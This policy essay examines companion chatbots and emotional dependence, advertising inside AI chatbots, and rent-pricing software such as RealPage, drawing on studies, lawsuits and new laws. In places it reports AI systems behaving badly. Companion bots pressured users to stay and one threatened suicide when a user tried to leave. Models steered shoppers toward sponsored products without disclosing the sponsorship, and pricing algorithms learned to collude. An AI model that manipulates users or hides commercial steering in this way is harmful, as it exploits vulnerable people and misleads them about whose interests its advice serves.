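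Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewing 16 people who had been in a romance with a companion chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their conversations with the chatbots. The chatbots coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common this behavior is, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences.

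### Evidence of dependence and of benefit

Young people in the UK use chatbots widely, but only a minority use them for company. On 24 November 2026, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published figures in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, together with a discussion paper on AI companions. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64 percent of adults. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9 percent had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

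Adults also use AI this way, often through general assistants. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults and found that one in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so every day, according to Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025).

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that such support is path-dependent, because a good experience with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose it next time. Their main evidence is an experiment run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed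 impersonal topics.

The comparison between topics is a strength because all the groups used the same chatbot for the same length of time. But the experiment recorded only what people said they preferred at the start and end of the month, so it does not show whether they confided in their friends less or whether the change lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, with a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users and a follow-up with 439 of them about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since someone whose friendships are failing may turn to a chatbot. By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which is evidence against lock-in.

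There is also evidence of benefits. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and others found that companion chatbots reduced loneliness, and some Replika users have reported fewer suicidal thoughts. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey linking attachment to a companion with both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self. Whether companions are addictive is also open to dispute. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people whom researchers assign to a companion may respond differently from those who seek one out.

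Regulators also lack a reliable measure of dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) mostly disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires, and their own accounts of dependence did not match the scales well. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tries to identify dependence from conversations instead. One participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This is a sign of dependence, but it also suggests that taking the chatbot away would leave the person with no one to confide in.

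### What happened when Replika changed its characters

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the chatbot app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play without warning users, whose chatbots now replied "let's change the subject" instead of joining in. Luka made this change worldwide, although the order covered only Italy.

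De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. Posts containing terms related to poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts, and those mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Moderators put up links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

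The mental health numbers are small, and keyword searches can mislead. When researchers read 100 posts on subjects such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles. But 32 posts blamed such struggles on the changes to Replika, which is hard to dismiss. Removing a companion's affection hurt some of the people regulators want to protect, whereas drivers lost little when refiners took lead out of petrol.

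The way a company makes the change can reduce this harm. In an experiment, 320 companion users imagined how they would feel after an update. They expected to mourn at a level of 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but they could go back to the old version. A regulator that bans a feature cannot offer everyone that choice, but it could apply the ban to new users first or phase it in. It also has a reason to act early, because a ban would hurt more people as more users become attached.

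### Lawsuits and new laws

Italy's regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. Neither Italian action was about emotional dependence.

In the United States, the first serious pressure came from lawsuits by families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with one of its characters. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and other families sued. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether its design was at fault.

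The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry can uncover internal evidence, but it does not require any company to change its product. The FTC has dealt with fake affection before. Chen and Hiniker recount that the dating company Match Group used messages such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell subscriptions. Match Group is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation.

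California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, followed in October 2025. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that provision.

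Twelve states had passed such laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require a notice that the chatbot is an AI and a procedure for suicidal users. The laws differ more on designs that create dependence.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Rhode Island | New York in force, Rhode Island from 2027 | Nothing beyond the notice and crisis procedure |
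| California | In force | Break reminders for minors |
| Connecticut | From 2027 | No companion for minors if it could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions |
| Most other state laws | Hawaii in force, the rest from 2027 | Generally, reasonable measures to protect minors from manipulation and dependence |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | No features likely to make minors emotionally dependent |

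A notice that a companion is a machine is unlikely to reduce dependence much, because paying users already know this. Such a notice also made no difference to people's judgment in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The stronger rules apply to minors, so adult subscribers get little more than the notice and a referral in a crisis. Replika users in the two surveys averaged 31 and 52 years old, which suggests that much of the income from attachment comes from adults the stronger rules don't cover.

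Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined four companion services and found serious gaps in basic safeguards for children. In Britain, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Some companion apps could fit that description and so fall outside the Act.

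### The European proposal

The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative practices, but legislators did not write it with artificial relationships in mind. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 of the proposal covers both companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

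Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependence. A companion chatbot might tell a lonely child that it missed them and promise always to be there. Each message looks harmless, and the harm may appear only after months. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

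Another part of the article, which is easier to enforce, would by default bar a chatbot from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. An inspector could check this by telling the chatbot something in one session and asking about it in the next. The rule would also make it easier to switch to another chatbot. But memory has good uses, and the safety exception matters if a child mentioned suicide in an earlier conversation.

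A ban on manipulative replies to users' goodbyes would be just as practical to enforce, because De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how to test for them without access to a company's internal systems. Regulators could apply the ban without defining emotional dependence, though it would not end that dependence.

### The argument against hasty rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, thinks many of these measures will fail. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent child suicides show a need for effective rules, but argues that legislators are copying weak social media policies, such as age checks for everyone, bans for minors and warnings about "addiction". Age checks make companies collect more personal data, and bans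 cut children off from useful tools. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, which could subject companies to conflicting requirements across states.

ITIF would instead have parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps and websites with age-restricted content could block it without checking anyone's identity. It also recommends better parental controls, more research and standards for conversations about suicide. It advises against time limits and against making a "scapegoat" of sycophancy.

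Shi and colleagues argued nearly the opposite two months earlier. They think rules like SB 243 are too narrow, because people come to rely on general assistants gradually and the problem isn't visible in any single conversation. They would limit memory in emotional conversations, stop companies from judging emotional support by engagement, and require independent audits of whether heavier users are lonelier.

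ITIF is right that "addiction" is a poor basis for law while researchers cannot agree on how to measure dependence, and the word-game trial supports its caution. Its worry about a patchwork of laws is reasonable, though the twelve that passed have more in common than the number of bills suggests. But the parental controls among its remedies do nothing for adults. Its remedies also leave the incentive in place, so a company that earns more when people find it hard to say goodbye will keep looking for ways to make it hard, and parents cannot inspect every reply.

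### Federal override and election spending

A practice can also become entrenched if the companies that profit from it gain influence over the rules. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

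Technology investors are spending heavily on elections as well. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI two years earlier. Meta set up its own political groups. Groups that support AI safeguards have also received money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one of them in February 2026.

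This spending targets AI regulation in general, of which companion chatbots are a small part. It has not stopped states from passing laws, since most of the twelve passed after Trump signed the order. The medicine makers' red clauses were more effective for a time because they kept the issue out of local newspapers, whereas the deaths of teenagers have put companion chatbots on front pages. Industry influence is more likely to weaken protections for adults. A federal law that spared only child-safety rules could prevent states from regulating how companions treat adults.

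## Advertising in chatbot answers

Most people who use a general chatbot pay nothing for it, so the companies behind chatbots have turned to the income that paid for newspapers, search engines and social media. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertising isn't deceptive in itself, and whether it becomes so depends on where the money enters. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy. The company could earn money from the question in at least three ways:

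- **An advert beside the answer.** The chatbot gives its own advice, and a box marked "sponsored" appears underneath. This deceives nobody who notices the label, provided the advert itself is honest.
- **A paid recommendation inside the answer.** A shoe maker pays for a sentence that recommends its shoes. This is deceptive if the sentence looks like the chatbot's own advice.
- **A model that favours a sponsor.** The company trains or instructs the model to prefer one brand. No single sentence is an advert, but the model praises that brand and finds small faults with the others. This is deceptive if the company lets users think the advice is impartial.

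*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission already treats an apparently objective ranking as deceptive if it hides that payment affected the order.

### What the companies do

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, OpenAI promised to keep adverts from influencing answers, label them, keep conversations private from advertisers, and always offer some way to avoid adverts. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adverts launched on 9 February for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans carry no adverts, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

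ChatGPT's adverts have stayed outside the answers, but OpenAI has steadily expanded the ways it targets and sells them. In January it planned to match adverts to the current conversation. By the launch it was also using past chats and earlier reactions to adverts. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI let advertisers pay by the click in April and allowed some health and finance adverts in August, having changed its rules four times since March.

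In October the news site 404 Media bought adverts in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and target the people on them. OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that it usually deletes the files within a day.

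European users have more control over what data OpenAI uses for adverts. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy lets it use past chats only with the user's consent. Without consent, the company can still use the current chat, location, time of day and device type.

An auction decides which advert appears. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model first uses several messages to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's exact formula isn't public, but online auctions commonly multiply each bid by the chance of a click. If one shoe maker bids $2 a click and its advert has a 1 percent chance of being clicked, the advert is worth 2 cents each time it is shown. A rival that bids $1 with a 3 percent chance wins because its advert is worth 3 cents.

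This usually favours relevant adverts, but it also gives the company a reason to care how the answer above the advert is worded. If a small change of wording raised the chance of a click from 3 to 4 percent, the company would earn a third more from the advert, even though no advertiser had paid for the change. OpenAI says in its help pages that adverts run on separate systems from the chat model. That separation would stop advertising from influencing the wording as long as nobody trains the model on advertising results.

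ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These figures project revenue from a short period over a full year, so the shopping peak inflates the last one. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, and it covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

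Google put adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and has since tested them in AI Mode, its conversational search. Its Gemini app, which has over a billion monthly users, did not yet carry adverts in early December 2026. *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google said in January it had no current plans for them. But *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google was hiring an engineering director to build adverts into the app, based on what several of a user's messages suggest they might buy.

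Microsoft has shown adverts in its chatbot since 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. This can make a conversation profitable even if no advert appears in it. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of adverts and paid product placement.

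Companies also offer personal agents that buy things for their users, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Google's free Gemini agent can shop and telephone businesses (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*). On some phones, Gemini can also operate food-delivery and taxi apps, where the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Confirmation protects people from purchases they don't want at all, but it protects them less against steering, because someone who approves a pizza may never see the cheaper one the agent passed over.

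### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer shoppers. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly selected one in five of the books on offer at random to be sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

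| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

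The accuracy score is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices from 27 to 61 percent. About 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, so the persuading chatbots changed the choices of roughly 41 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias.

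The chatbots mostly did this without lying, so an inspector who looked only for false statements would find few. They described sponsored books warmly and at length, and described the others flatly or with reservations. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more.

Participants who saw the warning and labels made sponsored choices 5.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points, and the two groups took part in different weeks. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the participants who saw them still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

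Hiding the chatbots' intent reduced sponsored choices by a third, though a company might still accept that loss. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 179 people. Participants struggled to spot adverts placed within a chatbot's answers and rated the answers higher when the adverts had no label. Once they learned about the adverts, they called them manipulative and intrusive.

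Participants may have been easier to persuade because they were only choosing books. Someone steered from one popular novel to another loses little, and participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. They also weren't spending their own money, and might have been more careful when choosing a loan or a laptop. But a real advertiser would target people who were already likely to want its product, which could make the persuasion stronger.

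### Whether models go along

Salvi and colleagues ordered their chatbots to persuade, whereas Wu and colleagues told 23 models that the booking site they worked for had sponsors and only suggested that they prioritise those airlines' flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

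A model that often recommends the cheaper option may still fail to disclose sponsorship. In another test, users asked to book with a particular airline, and every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored rival. In those cases, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with twelve models, ten of them freely downloadable. The ten recommended the expensive flight 47 percent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1 percent. Asking for a table is easy, but it only helps people who already suspect the advice. It would also do little for someone in financial trouble who asks for help and has no better option to compare. In a test of that situation, two older OpenAI models promoted payday lenders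 in all 200 trials.

A shopping agent can steer a shopper through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes simulated shoppers who answered a question from an agent before it chose a product. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of 40 cases, and the agent chose it in 16 cases after a neutral question. After a question that drew out only preferences in the sponsor's favour, the agent chose the sponsored product in 28 cases, and all 12 changed choices left the shopper worse off. The agent stayed within the shopper's budget every time. The test was small and simulated, but it shows why checking the final answer might not be enough.

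These experiments show what models do when someone instructs them to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or Google has given ChatGPT or Gemini such instructions. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot check this because they have no access to the training.

Outside auditors could do better than individual users by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts and counting how often each brand came up. If a brand's share of answers rose from 20 to 25 percent, about 1,100 answers from each type of account would be enough to detect the rise four times out of five. A fair comparison is difficult because paid accounts may use a different model and stored memories change the answers. Small technical choices also affect the results. Maier and colleagues' first attempt put the sponsored rate at 4.7 percent, where the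 original study implied about 65, because the model grading the answers had run out of room to reply.

### The search-engine precedent

Search engines faced the same conflict of interest. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described their search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they thought a company selling phone adverts would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They thought selling places in the results was worse, because users could not tell which pages deserved to be there and which had paid.

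Google began selling adverts two years later but kept them separate from the ordinary results. Some rivals sold places in the results, and in 2002 the FTC urged search companies to disclose such payments clearly. The large search engines settled on labelled adverts, so the more deceptive practice did not take over the market.

In 2013 the FTC wrote to search companies again because paid results had become harder to distinguish from other results. The same year Google replaced the coloured background behind its adverts with a small yellow label, which it later made green and then black. A company that tests each redesign against the previous one can make many small changes that each look harmless but together make adverts much harder to recognise.

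ChatGPT's adverts are now separate from its answers and clearly marked, much as Google's were in 2000. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, Battelle (2026) expects pressure to change that. Advertisers who pay by the click can compare ChatGPT with Google or Meta, and he argues that OpenAI will have to alter its product if ChatGPT performs worse. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. This would move advertising closer to the conversation, though not necessarily put paid sentences in answers.

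Regulators were slow to deal with steering that involved no adverts. The European Commission opened its case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 but did not rule until 2017 that Google had illegally favoured its own. Steering by a chatbot could be harder to investigate, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, while investigators in the Google case could look at a ranked list that was similar for many users.

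### Could it lock in?

OpenAI could give up adverts today without much difficulty. It projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, and even at the post-holiday rate of $3 billion a year, adverts would bring in less than a tenth of that. About 31 million more Go subscribers, roughly 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, would bring in as much as the adverts at the American price. But the company is aiming for $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If it gets there, its advertisers may have the kind of power over it that medicine makers had over newspapers through their red clauses.

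Users could also find it harder to switch assistants, because a rival's assistant would lack their stored profile. Suppose a person would value an assistant without adverts at $3 a month more than their current one, but would need three hours to teach it their preferences and reconnect their accounts. If they value their time at $20 an hour, switching would take 20 months to pay off, compared with less than two months if they could move everything in 15 minutes.

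Connected apps add an indirect network effect, because developers build for the most popular assistants. In October Google opened a preview that lets outside companies connect their apps to Search and Gemini, and more than 50 apps took part. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* that Google did not explain its fees, how it would rank the apps, or its terms for their data. Ranking matters most here, because an agent that always tries one taxi company first promotes that company without showing an advert.

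Google also has the advantage of default placement, since it can put Gemini on Android phones and in its own search engine. In September 2025, a US judge limited this advantage by barring Google from exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, though Google can still promote the app in its own products.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is lock-in yet. Companies replace their models every few months, so users have regular chances to compare chatbots. People can use two chatbots at once, and they can ask one to write out what it remembers about them and paste the list into a rival. Companies can also earn money from subscriptions, and Claude offers an alternative without adverts.

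As with flattery, competition does little about steering that users don't notice, so such steering could last even where switching is easy. A rival that promised impartial advice would also have trouble proving it, much as an honest medicine maker would have in 1905. Competition can limit labelled adverts more easily, because people who dislike them can see them and go elsewhere.

### Early rules or patience

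The International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank that generally favours light regulation, warns against intervening in AI markets too early. The short history of chatbots gives this warning some support, because ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot even though Google had far more users and data than OpenAI in 2022. A rule written for the assistants of 2026 might also suit later ones poorly, and Google could afford to comply more easily than a new company could.

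Early portability rules would keep options open, as Collingridge advised, and would be easier to introduce now, before each company has built its memory and app connections in its own way. European data protection law already gives people a right to move personal data they have provided from one service to another. It is less clear whether this right covers an assistant's inferences about them, such as that they are worried about money. Those inferences may be the most useful part of its memory. A useful rule would cover them and also let people move their permissions for connected apps.

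Portability also has risks. A file containing years of private conversations would be valuable to a thief, and a dishonest app developer could persuade people to hand it over. A rule could reduce this danger by requiring users' approval for each transfer and letting them leave out sensitive subjects. With that protection, the risks of acting early seem small compared with the difficulty of later separating users from an assistant that runs much of their lives.

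Portability would not help people who don't know they are being steered. For these people, Salvi and colleagues suggest a rule requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial objectives and let independent auditors examine the models' instructions. OpenAI already promises the separation, so making it binding should cost the company little in 2026. The company would resist the rule much more once a large part of its income came from the answers themselves.

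## Pricing algorithms: apartment rents and grocery tests

People often confuse two uses of pricing software. In one, competitors set their prices with the same algorithm, which may raise the price for everyone in a market. In the other, a single seller charges different people different prices for the same thing at the same time.

The best-known American case of shared pricing is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. RealPage agreed to change its methods more than three years after the press exposed them. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, ran tests that showed different prices to different shoppers, and ended them within two weeks of their becoming public.

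### How the rent software worked

The most detailed account is the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled before trial, so no court has tested its allegations, though many quote the company's own documents.

Landlords gave RealPage information that competitors normally keep from each other, including the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of each lease, and how many people had visited or applied. The software, called YieldStar and later AI Revenue Management, collected this data every night. It priced about 3 million apartments but could draw on records from over 16 million, because landlords who used RealPage's other programs had also agreed to share their data.

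For each floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom apartments, the software worked roughly as follows:

1. It chose a group of nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents.
2. It used their actual leases to find the bottom and top of the local range. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom, but it could go above the top.
3. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, partly from competitors' leases.
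4. It recommended a rent for the floor plan, then adjusted the price of each apartment for features such as the view and for when the lease would end.

Other rules favoured increases. The software recommended the day's calculated price if it would bring in more revenue than the previous day's, and the recent average if it would bring in less. When the software predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it could lower the target instead of the rent.

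A 2022 ProPublica investigation of RealPage reported that the company's chief executive had told investors about a large landlord that lowered its occupancy target from 97 or 98 percent to 95 percent and saw revenue rise by 3 to 4 percent. If nothing else changed, the landlord's rents must have gone up by about 5 to 7 percent to bring in that much revenue with more apartments empty.

Property managers could reject a recommendation, but accepting was easier. They could accept all the day's rents at once, but had to give a written business reason for each rejection. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. The software could also accept its own recommendations automatically, within default limits of a 3 percent change a day or 8 percent a week. RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch this feature on with the limits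 set to zero, so that the advisers would only have to persuade them to raise the limits later.

How often landlords followed the software's recommendations depends on the definition. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of them. The Department of Justice counts only final rents within 1 percent of the recommendation, and puts the average at 40 to 50 percent for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023. More than 85 percent of final rents were within 5 percent of the recommendation. The 85 percent figure is weak evidence of influence, since a manager who ignored the software might often have chosen a rent in that range.

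### Why landlords preferred a shared system

Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments let at $2,000 a month, which brings in $200,000. If it alone raises the rent to $2,100, eight tenants leave for cheaper buildings and its income falls to $193,200. If its competitors raise their rents too, only two tenants leave and its income rises to $205,800. The increase is profitable only if competitors also raise their rents. One RealPage executive said landlords using the company's software would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

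The software also had increasing returns, because each new landlord added data that made it more attractive to the next. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80 percent of the market for such software. One landlord said it gave her "chills" to think of the disadvantage of not having YieldStar when others were using it. A landlord who stopped using the software while others kept it would lose information about competitors' rents and might gain little, much as a website that gives up tracking cookies while others keep them loses income to those sites.

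Lease Rent Options, a rival program, relied mainly on public market data, and its developer told ProPublica that he had designed it that way to avoid any suspicion of collusion. RealPage, the dominant company, bought it in 2017 after the Justice Department had examined the merger for months and let it proceed. The department later alleged that some users entered information they had obtained directly from competitors, but the program had still shown that landlords could have pricing software without pooling their private data.

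### How much rents rose

RealPage advertised that its software could help landlords "outperform the market 3% to 7%". This sales claim is about a landlord's results relative to other landlords', so it does not show how much the software raised rents across a city. ProPublica found that rents at a Seattle building whose owner used RealPage's YieldStar software had risen 42 percent since 2012, compared with 33 percent at similar buildings downtown. A single building is weak evidence that the software raised rents, and landlords may also have been more likely to buy it where rents were already rising.

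The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made a more careful estimate by identifying which management companies had adopted pricing software and matching them with apartment records from 2005 to 2019. They tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by users of the same software taking account of each other's profits. The second model, coordination, fitted better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the average rent in buildings using the software. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers adapted their approach and estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

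Both estimates depend on assumptions about how readily tenants would move and what landlords would have charged without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users cut rents more than other landlords did in downturns. This supports RealPage's defence that its software responds to demand, and fits less well with the government's claim that the program resisted cuts. Landlords blame high rents on the housing shortage, which surely explains much more of the increase than $25 or $70 a month. But coordination can raise rents too, and it is more profitable during a shortage because tenants have fewer places to go.

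### Collusion without an agreement

US law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows them to watch each other and reach high prices independently. RealPage's critics could point to contracts, pooled data and meetings where landlords discussed their plans, but algorithms might produce the same high prices without leaving such evidence.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each used a simple learning method that tried prices at random, recorded the profit, and gradually settled on whatever had paid best, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

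Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the firms' average profit, π_N is their profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is what they would earn by acting as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The algorithms typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. With three firms the figure was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. They had learned to punish undercutting, as human cartels do to keep their members from lowering prices. But this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly changed. If prices were set once a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. Companies could train algorithms in simulations first, but the experiment does not show that the strategies would still work in a real market.

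Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change, but not whether software made it, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts, or faster after a rival's change. They treated a station as a likely adopter if at least two of these changes occurred at about the same time. Because stations that buy software may differ from others in many ways, the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which an individual station does not control.

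A 2020 working paper on gas stations estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised average profit margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted and did not change if only one did. A program that merely helped a station understand its customers should have raised a lone adopter's margins too. Margins also took about a year to rise, as they might if the algorithms were learning. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations used the algorithms and could not examine the software.

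An outsider who sees two gas stations or two apartment buildings raise prices together cannot tell whether they colluded or their costs rose. Tenants have even less information than drivers, because each apartment is different and the rents other tenants actually pay are private.

### From exposure to settlement

The Justice Department had seen a similar practice among airlines, which used shared software in the 1980s to exchange planned fares. The department estimated that this cost passengers more than a billion dollars between 1988 and 1992. One of YieldStar's main architects had run revenue management at Alaska Airlines, one of the eight airlines that settled. A trade group cited by ProPublica said the rent software reached "critical mass" in about 2016. ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022.

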